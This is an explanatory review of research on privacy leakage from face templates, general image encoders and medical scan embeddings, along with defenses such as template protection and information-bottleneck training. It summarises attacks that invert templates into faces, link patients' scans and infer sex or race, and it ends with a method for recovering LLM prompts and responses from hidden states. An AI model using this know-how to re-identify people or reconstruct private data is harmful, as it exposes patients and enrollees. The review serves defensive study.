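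Splitting a template across several servers did not fully stop the attack either. Faces generated from less than a third of the template's numbers, with zeros in place of the rest, still passed one of the systems 32.5% of the time. That test used a lenient false-accept rate of 1%. George and colleagues put the usual target in large deployments between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and fewer of these faces would pass at those rates.

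### Fooling the matcher and looking like the person

A generated face can nearly match the victim's embedding without looking much like them. Shen and colleagues therefore compared each reconstruction with the photo used to make the template and, separately, with other photos of the same person. Their inverter has separate networks for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another that combines them into a complete face. They attacked templates from the widely used encoder ArcFace and tested the reconstructions on ArcFace and on encoders not used in training. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions accepted at a false-accept rate of 0.1%.

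| Test photos | Encoder that judges the match | Same photo | Another photo of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, news photos | ArcFace | 99.9 | 95.1 |
| LFW | ElasticFace | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| LFW | FaceNet | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| AgeDB, photos taken at different ages | ArcFace | 99.1 | 33.0 |
| AgeDB | ElasticFace | 85.7 | 24.9 |
| AgeDB | FaceNet | 57.0 | 14.3 |

The "same photo" results for ArcFace are weak evidence of likeness, because training rewarded the inverter for reproducing ArcFace's own vector. Faces from an older inverter matched the original photo 99.8% of the time but matched other photos of the person only 69.8% of the time. Matches with other photos on other encoders are better evidence that the face resembles the person. The low figures for AgeDB may partly reflect aging, which also makes real photos harder to match. Shen and colleagues assume an attacker with only query access,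 but this training would normally require ArcFace's parameters.

In an online survey with 156 valid responses, participants saw a reconstruction and chose the original from four photos. They were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the three wrong photos were random, so a reconstruction with the right sex, age and skin color would often have been enough to pick out the original. A harder test would use photos of people who look similar to the victim.

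Pixel comparisons are a poor substitute for human judges. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured pixel differences between the original and reconstructed eyes, nose, mouth and eyebrows. On templates from an unfamiliar encoder, an older inverter's faces matched the right person no more often than chance, while the new inverter's matched 37% of the time. Yet the older inverter had the lower pixel error. A bland average face may score well on this measure without resembling anyone in particular.

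The new inverter is meant for a thief who doesn't know which encoder produced the templates. It combines five networks, each trained on templates from a different encoder, and weights them by how much the stolen template resembles each type. For six encoders outside the training set, 25% to 37% of the reconstructed faces matched the original photo at a false-accept rate of 0.1%, and about 15% to 17% matched another photo of the same person. This is surprising because the same position in a vector generally means different things in separately trained encoders, and each of the five networks alone did no better than about 1% on templates from unfamiliar encoders. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

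### What the biometric standard requires

*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) lists irreversibility, unlinkability and renewability as the three requirements of ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric information. Irreversibility means nobody can recover the original biometric data from what the system stores. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether templates in two databases belong to the same person. Renewability means an operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a new one.

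Ordinary deep templates meet none of the three. Attackers can turn them back into faces, and two templates of one person are similar by design. A new photo does not renew a leaked template, because the same encoder will return nearly the same vector. Changing the encoder means enrolling everyone again, and an adapter like the one Han and colleagues trained might still link the old vectors to the new.

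Operators can instead transform each template with a secret key before storing it. PolyProtect, one such method, takes five consecutive numbers from the template and computes

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅,

where v₁ to v₅ are the template's numbers and the key consists of the coefficients c and the exponents e. The next five numbers give p₂, and so on, although successive groups may overlap. More overlap makes recognition more accurate but preserves more information about the original. Each person normally gets their own key, so the operator can replace a leaked template by changing the key.

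A key may not protect a face template if the key leaks too. In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) assume the attacker has both the key and the protected template. The attacker adjusts a guessed template until its transformed version points in the same direction as the stolen one. This attack can invert templates protected with random keys, and it works better than minimizing the ordinary distance between the two, as earlier tests of PolyProtect did. The researchers therefore propose testing each new key with this attack before using it, and drawing another until the attack fails. Keys chosen this way made inversion much harder, but a better attack might still succeed against them.

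Han and colleagues also trained adapters on protected templates. For PolyProtect, one recognition system accepted 50% of the resulting faces, but the other three accepted only 6% to 15%, not much more than without an adapter. For another method, MLP-Hash, the four systems accepted 55% to 82%. However, the researchers used one MLP-Hash key for everyone, and the method is designed to give each user their own. With a shared key, the attacker can treat the encoder and the transformation as a single new encoder and train an adapter for it as usual.

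Unlinkability can also conflict with the operator's needs. An aid agency may need to check whether someone has registered twice, but separate keys make the same person's two templates look unrelated. In a follow-up, *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) show that one carefully chosen key can serve everyone and still resist their inversion attack. With a shared key, the agency can find duplicates, but so can anyone who steals the database. Renewal also carries a risk, because an attacker who collects several protected versions of the same template can try to combine them. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) tests this attack.

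A template can leak through login results even if it stays encrypted. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that submits many login attempts and reconstructs the template from the yes-or-no answers alone. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* argues that this weakness comes from authentication itself, whatever the protection method. The attack depends on repeated attempts, so limiting them should help.

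### Sex and ethnicity from a template

An attacker can profile people from their face templates without reconstructing their faces. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained attack models on labeled ArcFace templates and tested them on other people from different photo collections. The best model identified sex with 96.0% accuracy and ethnicity, in four groups, with 90.0%. These figures average the accuracy for each group, so guessing would give 50% and 25%. Unlike Song and Shmatikov's attacks, which were trained and tested within one dataset, this one works with labels from another source. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes a small network that predicts age, sex and race directly from some protected templates.

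A trait such as recorded sex is hard to separate from identity because it is the same in every photo of a person. Anyone who can match a template to a known person also learns that person's sex. Öztürk and colleagues state formally that if a template always determines who someone is, and identity determines the trait, then the template also determines the trait. Removing the trait completely must therefore make recognition less accurate. A more modest goal is to stop an attacker from guessing the sex of people for whom the attacker has no labeled template.

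TEMPER pursues this goal without changing the encoder. It multiplies each 512-number template by a matrix to get a shorter one, r, with 22 or 42 numbers, for instance. As in adversarial censoring, it trains against a classifier, which estimates the probability q(c) of each trait value c from r. The matrix changes to increase the entropy of the prediction,

H(q) = −Σ q(c) log q(c).

For sex, entropy is highest when the classifier gives each answer a probability of one half. The aim is to make the classifier uncertain rather than wrong, because reversing the answers of a classifier that is confidently wrong about everyone would still reveal each person's sex.

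Giving everyone the same template would achieve this but make recognition impossible. TEMPER therefore also penalizes

(r·r′ − x·x′)²

for two photos of the same person, where x and x′ are the original templates, scaled to length one like r and r′. If all templates were identical, r·r′ would always be 1, which is higher than the similarity between most real pairs of photos.

After training, Öztürk and colleagues discarded the classifier and trained four new kinds of attacker on the finished templates, including a deep neural network and a nearest-neighbor search. They report results for the most successful one. Training new attackers mattered because, in one variant of TEMPER, the original classifier was nearly at chance, at 51.8% or less, while a new network reached at least 62.2%. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same kind of gap with text. Similarly, a neural network could still identify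 sex with 96.0% accuracy after LEACE, a concept-erasure method designed to block only linear classifiers.

The table compares TEMPER with shortening the templates by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which templates vary most and uses no trait labels. The last column gives the percentage of genuine pairs accepted at a false-accept rate of 0.1%.

| Stored template | Best attack on sex (%) | Genuine pairs accepted (%) |
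|---|---|---|
| Original, 512 numbers | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| PCA, 42 numbers | 70.7 | 92.0 |
| PCA, 22 numbers | 58.4 | 82.3 |
| TEMPER, 42 numbers, weak entropy term | 54.5 | 92.1 |
| TEMPER, best setting near chance | At most 52.5 | 82.4 |

Shortening the template to 22 numbers accounts for more than 80% of TEMPER's reduction in leakage. The entropy term matters more for longer templates, where it removes leakage with little loss of recognition. When the protection is strong enough to reduce the attack to chance, the system rejects 17.6% of genuine pairs instead of 2.4%. At a false-accept rate of one in 10,000, it rejects 29.0% instead of 3.7%. The weaker setting seems better for most uses, since it rejects only 7.9% at the first threshold and leaves the attacker less than five points above chance.

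Ethnicity is harder to hide. Against attackers trained on the original photo collection, TEMPER reduced accuracy to at most 27.5% while the system still accepted 79.6% of genuine pairs. The researchers then trained attackers on half of the people in the test collection and attacked the other half. Attacker accuracy exceeded 27.5% at every ethnicity setting they tried, although it stayed at 30.0% or below for the two best. For one setting that had kept recognition at 95.0%, it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. An attacker with labeled templates similar to the victims' could therefore undo much of the protection. Each version of TEMPER also removes only one trait.

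### Identity in general image encoders

Many companies compare images without intending to recognize anyone, for instance to find forged documents photographed against the same background. They use general encoders such as CLIP or the copy detector SSCD. These comparisons don't require information about who is pictured. George and colleagues, who work at the identity-verification company Persona, measured how much of that information the embeddings reveal.

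In one study, an attacker uses labeled photos of 320 people to learn a linear map that brings vectors of the same person together. The researchers then tested the map on 80 other people at a false-accept rate of about one in 10,000. With 16 training photos per person, the attacker matched 19.8% of same-person pairs using CLIP vectors of photos from CelebA, a celebrity dataset. ArcFace, a face-recognition model, reached 94.0%.

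To reduce this leakage, George and colleagues average the vectors of each person in a training set and find the directions in which these averages differ most. If the columns of U are the strongest 192 or 256 of these directions, the projection

P = I − UUᵀ

removes them from any vector and leaves the rest unchanged. The company computes P once and then applies it to every embedding. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs matched before and after a projection computed from VGGFace2, another collection of faces. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet as a percentage of its accuracy before the projection.

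| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after | ImageNet accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 2.3 | 100.7 |
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 99.2 |
| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 93.5 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 83.3 |

CLIP and DINOv2 lose little accuracy at classifying objects, while DINOv3 loses a noticeable amount. SSCD loses the most, but it isn't used to classify objects, and its accuracy at detecting copies fell by only a few percent.

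After the projection, an attacker can still match 10.2% of CLIP's genuine pairs. That is about a thousand times the chance rate of about 0.01%, so George and colleagues understate the remaining leakage when they describe it as near chance. The measurements are also unstable. CLIP's leakage on CelebA before the projection was 19.8% in one test and 7.3% in another with apparently the same settings. The CelebA test used only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure a false-accept rate of one in 10,000.

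A neural network attacker matched 26.9% of CLIP's pairs on CelebA before a projection computed from CelebA itself was applied, and 0.5% afterward. But the linear attacker still matched 13.0% after the same projection, and a well-trained network should do at least as well, so the 0.5% probably reflects a weak attack.

Four inversion methods produced a matching face for 67% to 100% of ArcFace templates but for at most 9% of the general encoders' vectors. The projection made no consistent difference. Inversion may fail on the general encoders partly because they respond strongly to the background, so two pictures of different people in the same room can have more similar vectors than two pictures of one person in different places. Even when inversion fails, someone could still link a person's pictures by searching an image index.

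## Medical embeddings shared in place of scans

Hospitals and companies also run medical scans through general encoders and share the vectors with outside researchers, mostly for practical reasons but also for privacy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that medical centers that share embeddings instead of images save on storage, data transfer and the computing needed to train models. *Fairness Of AI Models in vector embedded Chest X-ray representations* (Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues) presents embeddings as a solution to the privacy concerns that keep hospitals from sharing data.

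### A public release of chest X-ray embeddings

In February 2023, Google researchers published a vector for every image in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of more than 370,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. In *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) cite the size of the images and the computing power they require as the reasons for releasing the vectors. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so at 32 bits per number the set takes up about six gigabytes, and a researcher can train a disease classifier on it without a graphics card. PhysioNet, the repository that hosts the files, limits access to credentialed users who have completed research training and signed a data use agreement.

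The encoder, CXR Foundation, learned from 821,544 X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal. Training moved vectors with the same label together and vectors with different labels apart. An embedding that kept only what this task needs could be a single number, the probability that the X-ray is abnormal, but nobody could use that number to find a particular disease. The release is useful because the encoder learned more than its training labels required, which Song and Shmatikov call overlearning.

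This extra information includes facts about the patient. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, predicted age, sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance from the vectors of CXR Foundation and a second encoder. (Their CXR Foundation vectors had 1,376 numbers, so they may not have used the released files.) When they removed the half of the numbers that mattered most for the predictions and retrained, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01. Bahre and colleagues had suggested that weaker demographic signals in such embeddings might make diagnoses fairer. Both can be true, because a weaker signal can still be strong enough for an attacker to use.

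### Linking two scans of the same brain

To link a published vector to a patient, an attacker needs the public encoder and another scan of the same person, perhaps from a different clinic. If that scan is labeled with a name, a match also identifies the patient.

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on five encoders in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*. AnatCL, 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL were trained on brain scans, DINO-ViT on ordinary photographs. SAM-Med3D was trained to outline organs in many kinds of medical scan. None of the five was trained to recognize patients.

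The scans came from two datasets that none of the encoders had trained on. Both include people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. OASIS-2 covers 150 people with two to five scans each, usually a year or more apart. MIRIAD covers 69 people with four to twelve scans each, taken over two weeks to two years. Bajar and colleagues dropped 185 MIRIAD scans that repeated another scan from the same session, because they would have been too easy to match.

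The attack needs no training. It takes each scan's vector z in turn and measures its Canberra distance to the vector z′ of every other scan in the dataset,

d(z, z′) = Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (|zₖ| + |z′ₖ|),

where k runs over the positions in the vector. Dividing by the size of the two numbers keeps a few large entries from dominating the result. The attack succeeds if the nearest vector belongs to the same person.

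For attribute inference, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the patient's recorded sex. They tested it only on people whose scans they had not used to train it. The table gives both results as percentages. Accuracy for sex is the average of the accuracies for men and women.

| Encoder | Linked, OASIS-2 | Linked, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
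|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1 | 99.4 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4 | 97.5 | 78.9 | 87.2 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5 | 97.1 | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6 | 97.3 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9 | 77.5 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Guessing | 0.7 | 1.4 | 50 | 50 |

Linkage is easier on MIRIAD than on the other dataset because there are fewer people to confuse, the scans are closer together in time, and the attacker has more scans of each person to match against. When Bajar and colleagues kept only two to five scans per person, the rate fell to 59.1% for SAM-Med3D but stayed above 91% for the other four encoders.

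These rates would probably be lower in a real attack. Every scan in the test had at least one other scan of the same person to match, but a real attacker would not know whether a patient was in the release. A hospital may also publish vectors for many thousands of people, and each additional person adds a chance of a wrong match.

Matches may also come from the way a scan was taken. Bajar and colleagues describe a dispute over a 2025 study in which Nebbia and colleagues used embeddings to match patients' eye scans and chest X-rays. Engelmann and colleagues replied in 2026 that near-identical images explained the matches. For brain scans, there is good evidence that anatomy alone is enough for a match. Bajar and colleagues linked 75.0% of the OASIS-2 scans and 99.9% of the MIRIAD scans using just 15 standard measurements of each brain and no learned embedding. They did not test matching between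 scans from different hospitals. *Revealing Eye-dentity* (Seibel, Brügge and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar question for retinal scans, with matching both within and across devices.

Some researchers are less worried. In a March 2026 commentary, summarized in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, they argue that several factors make it harder to re-identify patients through such models, and that safeguards in model design and policy could lower the risk further. Bajar and colleagues claim only that replacing scans with embeddings does not by itself make data anonymous. They cite July 2026 guidelines in which the European Data Protection Board asks whether anyone can isolate a person's record, link it to another or infer something from it.

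### Why the most linkable encoder hid sex best

AnatCL's vectors were the easiest to link and the least accurate for predicting sex. SAM-Med3D's were the hardest to link but ranked second for predicting sex, behind Brain-MRI-SSL's.

This is possible because the two attacks need different information. Linking scans requires features that stay the same in one person and differ between people, while inferring sex requires a feature that differs in the same way between most men and most women. A vector containing only the patient's sex would reveal it perfectly but match half the population. If a vector instead held measurements that stay the same in one person and vary between people, but have the same distribution in both sexes, it would link a patient's scans without revealing the patient's sex.

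AnatCL is somewhat like the second case. Its training brought the embeddings of people with similar ages, and of people with similar values on three anatomical measures, closer together. Bajar and colleagues could link scans almost as well with those three measures as with the full embedding. They caution that the encoders also differ in design, training data and scan preparation, so the training objective may not be the main cause. For example, AnatCL receives detailed maps of gray matter, while SAM-Med3D receives scans with no brain-specific preparation.

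A hospital therefore can't choose an encoder by testing for only one risk. Sex is hard to predict from AnatCL embeddings, but that also does little to protect patients because, as with face templates, anyone who matches an embedding to a named record will probably learn the patient's sex anyway.

A third risk, that an attacker could tell which patients were in a classifier's training data, may follow yet another pattern. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested for this risk in small disease classifiers they trained on chest X-ray embeddings. On one dataset, patients whose sex, race or age was easier to read from their embeddings were no easier to detect in the training data. The three encoders ranked in the same order for both risks, but three are too few to draw a conclusion.

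### Weak and strong attackers

Bajar and colleagues tried only one classifier for sex and one distance for linkage, so some of the figures may be low more because the attacks were weak than because the embeddings lack the information. A matcher trained on pairs of scans might link more of SAM-Med3D's vectors. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell whether two chest X-rays showed the same person. It reached an AUROC of 0.994, though it worked from the images rather than from embeddings.

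The choice of attacker can determine whether a leak is found. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could classify patients' race from medical images, even when the images were heavily corrupted. Radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so nobody could have found this leak by looking at the scans.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared several attackers on the same embeddings. They embedded images from MIMIC-CXR with six encoders trained to match chest X-rays with written reports. They first plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis and colored the points by sex, race and age. The groups were thoroughly mixed, so someone relying on the plots might have concluded that the embeddings did not contain these attributes.

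They then trained three classifiers for each attribute, keeping all images of a patient in the same part of the data:

- **Nearest neighbors** gives a vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it.
- **A linear probe** multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.
- **A small neural network** adds one hidden layer, which lets it respond to combinations of numbers.

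The table gives the AUROC for sex and race, where 0.5 is chance.

| Encoder | Sex, neighbors | Sex, linear | Sex, network | Race, neighbors | Race, linear | Race, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
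| CheXzero | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

All three classifiers predicted sex and age better than chance for every encoder. For age, the network's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84. For race, it was at least 0.67 for all six encoders. Nearest neighbors was close to chance on race for five of the six, so race would look well hidden if an attacker used only that method. The linear probe was near or below chance on race for BioViL and BioViL-T but slightly better than the network for CXR-CLIP.

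Nearest neighbors probably fails because it compares whole vectors. Two X-rays can have similar vectors because the patients have the same disease or a similar build, and these similarities can hide a weak signal of race. A linear probe can ignore most of the vector, but it misses an attribute that appears only in nonlinear combinations of several numbers. Some of the gap may also come from poor training. A linear probe that scores 0.45, as BioViL's did for race, has learned nothing that carries over to new patients.

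The simpler classifiers' failure therefore proved little about the embeddings, and a larger network or more labeled patients might recover even more than this network did. A hospital that tests a defense only with a linear probe can likewise badly overestimate its protection. After Askari and Golnari applied a concept-erasure method to vectors from the encoder RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small network still reached 0.994.

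### Whether sex and age are irrelevant

One objection is that a medical embedding should contain sex and age. Zheng (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, predicted both from embeddings of chest CT scans, and race with an AUROC of 0.878. Zheng notes that information about sex and age might help doctors personalize care as well as expose patients. Brains shrink with age, so the same amount of shrinkage is more worrying at 60 than at 85. An encoder that discarded age could therefore be worse for detecting dementia.

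Whether an attribute is irrelevant depends on the task for which the hospital shared the data. Age, for example, could be necessary for dementia research but unnecessary for finding broken ribs. He and colleagues start from an authorized task, such as detecting a collapsed lung, and ask what the embedding reveals about a sensitive attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. In their hospital example, the attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube.

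But information that the task needs can still cause beyond-task leakage, as in the two-bit example. If age improves a diagnosis, removing it from the embedding may reduce accuracy, and keeping it may expose the patient. The hospital could instead try to remove age from the embedding and share it as a separate field, so that it discloses age deliberately and only to recipients who need it.

Some attributes that embeddings reveal, such as a patient's type of health insurance, seem to have no diagnostic use. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) predicted insurance type from X-rays that showed no visible disease, with an AUROC of about 0.70. They used images, but Santos and colleagues found that embeddings reveal insurance type too.

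General releases such as Google's are harder, because they have no single task. Google offers the vectors for training any kind of X-ray classifier, and nobody can list in advance everything those classifiers will need. The hospital could name attributes to remove, but it could not ask for an embedding that keeps only what the task requires.

### Rebuilding the scan

Researchers have had less success reconstructing scans than faces or short texts. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* tests a two-step attack on 16 encoders, 12 of them specialized for medicine, with seven datasets of X-rays, eye images and tissue samples. The attacker recovers the embeddings of the training images from a fine-tuned model's parameters, then tries to turn those embeddings into pictures. The first step worked better for X-rays than for the other two kinds of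 image. The second step produced no recognizable images, and the researchers rate the current risk as low.

This is only indirect evidence about released embeddings. Someone who downloads a hospital's vectors has the exact numbers and can skip the first step, which may introduce errors. With a public encoder and public X-rays, they could also produce as many pairs of scans and vectors as they wanted and train an inverter on them, much as Han and colleagues did with faces. Existing inversion methods may have failed here too because the attacker was weak.

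*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that embeddings lose information about small lesions, so no inverter could reliably restore it. This loss makes the embedding less useful medically but does little to protect privacy, since a reconstruction could get a small lesion wrong and still show the patient's build or an implant.

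## Training an encoder to keep only what its task needs

Censoring and projection remove only the attributes that someone has specified. A hospital might remove sex and race from its embeddings and still reveal patients' type of health insurance. Training for minimality avoids the need to guess what an attacker will want by penalizing the encoder for every bit it keeps about the input, whatever that bit describes. The encoder should therefore keep only the bits that help with the task enough to outweigh the penalty.

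### A price on every bit

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed this objective, the information bottleneck, in 1999. The encoder maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z),

which is the embedding's information about the task answer minus β times its information about the input. The weight β is the price of one bit about the input, measured in bits about the answer.

In the two-bit example, the input consists of A (whether a scan shows a shadow) and B (whether the patient smokes), and the task answer Y matches A 90% of the time. An embedding that keeps both bits scores 0.531 − 1.722β, one that keeps only A scores 0.531 − β, and a constant scores 0. For any positive β, keeping only A therefore scores higher than keeping both bits, even though the objective does not label smoking as private.

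But once bits have a price, an exact copy of A is not the best embedding either, because the last bit of certainty about A costs more than it is worth. The best encoder flips A at random with a probability p that satisfies

0.8 log₂((1−q)/q) = β log₂((1−p)/p), with q = 0.1 + 0.8p,

where q is the resulting error rate for Y. The left side is the information about Y that a little more noise would lose, and the right side is what the noise would save. From β = 0.64 upward, no information about A is worth its price. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the chance of reconstructing the whole input.

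| β | A flipped | Y predicted correctly | B guessed correctly | Both bits guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, if the encoder keeps both bits | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.10 | Almost 0 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.37 | 1 | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 82 | 74 | 72 |
| 0.62 | 25 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.64 or more | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Even a small penalty on the information the encoder keeps removes the excess information about B without hurting task performance. Once that excess is gone, increasing the penalty reduces performance on both the task and the attack.

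The bottleneck also limits what an attacker can learn about attributes nobody has thought of. A secret S can reach the embedding only through the input, so I(S;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z). This cap protects identity better than simple traits. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits, while recorded sex takes at most one. An embedding with three bits of information could therefore reveal everyone's recorded sex while identifying few of them.

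The objective penalizes all bits equally, regardless of the harm they could do, so a bit about a patient's HIV status adds the same penalty as a bit about the scanner. The objective is also an average over all inputs, so an encoder that fully identified one patient in 10,000 would add less than 0.01 bits to I(X;Z) and barely increase the penalty.

### Noise as a bottleneck

Computing I(X;Z) exactly would require the probability of every possible image or text. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with a bound that a network can optimize. For each input, their encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for every position in the vector, then draws the embedding at random from the corresponding bell curves:

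z = μ + σε,

where ε is fresh random noise. Because the randomness enters only through ε, training can still adjust μ and σ by following gradients.

Training minimizes the error of a classifier that reads z, plus β times the penalty

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1).

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the input's bell curves lie from a fixed reference curve with mean 0 and spread 1. A position that uses the reference curve for every input adds no penalty and carries no information about the input. To tell inputs apart, the encoder has to move the mean or reduce the spread, and either change raises the penalty.

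The penalty, averaged over inputs, is an upper bound on I(X;Z), sometimes a loose one. Suppose an encoder uses a mean of 2 for half of all inputs and −2 for the other half, with a spread of 1. It conveys less than one bit, but the average penalty is 2.9 bits. In *Variational Leakage*, Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues (2021) reduce this overestimate by training another network to estimate how far the embeddings as a whole depart from the reference curve, then subtracting that estimate from the penalty.

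Ian Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck charges only for information beyond the answer, I(X;Z|Y). Since the embedding depends on the answer only through the input,

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

In the two-bit example, the embedding that keeps A holds 0.469 bits beyond the answer, and the one that keeps both holds 1.191. In theory, the two objectives favor the same encoders once their weights are adjusted to match, but networks approximate them differently. As *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) explains, the conditional version gives each class its own reference curve. The encoder is then penalized for differences among pictures of cats, but not for placing them far from pictures of dogs.

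Fischer's ideal is an embedding that keeps all the input's information about the answer and nothing else. Stadler and colleagues measure leakage more strictly, using the most revealing attribute an attacker could choose, but their measure is zero for the same embeddings as Fischer's.

### Hiding a named secret

The privacy funnel looks similar to the bottleneck but has a different purpose. It maximizes

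I(X;Z) − α I(S;Z),

where S is a secret that the designer has chosen. Information about the input, a cost in the bottleneck, is here the benefit.

In the two-bit example, if the secret is smoking and α is above 1, the best embedding encodes only whether A and B agree. They agree for 80% of smokers and 80% of nonsmokers, so the embedding reveals nothing about smoking, yet it still holds 0.72 bits of information about the input. But it is useless to the radiologist, because shadows are equally common whether or not the two bits agree. The funnel suits someone who knows what to hide and wants to keep the data generally useful, but not someone who wants to keep only what a particular task needs.

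*Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) combines the two ideas in an objective with separate terms for information about the input, the secret and the task answer. Song and Shmatikov's information penalty has the same three terms.

Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, replace the price on the secret with an absolute rule. They maximize I(Z;Y) subject to

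I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(S;Z) = 0,

so the embedding has a budget of R bits and must be statistically independent of the secret.

In the two-bit example with smoking as the secret, the best such embedding has three values: "shadow", "no shadow" and "no answer". The encoder always reveals A when A and B disagree, but only one time in four when they agree, and otherwise outputs "no answer". Each value comes equally often from smokers and nonsmokers, so an attacker can only guess who smokes. The embedding predicts Y correctly 66% of the time, compared with 90% without the rule. The encoder needs B as an input to hide it, so the hospital would have to record who smokes.

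This embedding uses 0.72 bits. Zhong and colleagues study smaller budgets, which force the encoder to give up still more information about the answer. They prove that their algorithm reaches a solution that small changes can't improve, though a better one may exist. For larger budgets, a standard method called linear programming finds the optimum.

Perfect privacy is possible only if some change in how common the different inputs are would alter the probabilities of the task answers without altering those of the secret. No such change exists if the task is to detect smoking and smoking is also the secret. Even where perfect privacy is possible, the rule also forbids fundamental leakage, so an embedding that revealed the correct answer in the example would break it.

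The theory assumes that the designer has a finite list of possible inputs and knows how often each occurs with every answer and every secret. That may be realistic for a survey with a few multiple-choice questions but not for chest X-rays, so a hospital could not apply the algorithm directly to its images.

### Attacks on bottleneck encoders

Atashin and colleagues tested whether raising β protects a secret that the designer did not anticipate. They colored 70,000 handwritten digits red, green or blue, and trained encoders to recognize the digit. They then froze each encoder and trained a new attack network to predict the color from the encoder's embeddings. Color was independent of the digit, so if an encoder had kept only the digit, the attack network would have done no better than chance.

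Leakage fell as β rose, and encoders could reach the same accuracy on digits while revealing less about color. Shorter embeddings also leaked less. The researchers saw the same trends with celebrity photos, where the tasks and secrets were correlated. In one test, the encoder recognized gender and the attacker tried to infer whether the person wore heavy makeup. Because the two are correlated, no value of β can reduce the attacker to guessing without also ruining the classifier.

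Color is unusually easy to remove because it has only three values and is unrelated to the task, so an encoder can ignore it and still recognize digits. A patient's age or build, however, affects the same pixels as the disease. Song and Shmatikov's information penalty likewise worked well against leakage of scene type but failed on photographs of heads.

Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, used a variational bottleneck to stop reconstruction. In their setting, a customer runs the first and last layers of a language model and a cloud server runs the rest, so the server receives hidden states but no text. Their attack first makes a rough estimate of the response by running the server's output through the public version of the last layers, and of the prompt by using a small inverter trained on 50 examples. It then adjusts these estimates, a short stretch of text at a time,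 until they produce the observed hidden states. Across three models and three datasets, the attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on a combined measure of how well it recovered prompts and responses.

The defense inserts a bottleneck layer between the customer's first layers and the server. The layer adds noise during fine-tuning and use, and training applies the same KL penalty as above. A second penalty pushes the customer's last layers away from the public version, so the server can no longer use that version to read the responses. Gu and colleagues report strong protection with minimal effect on task performance.

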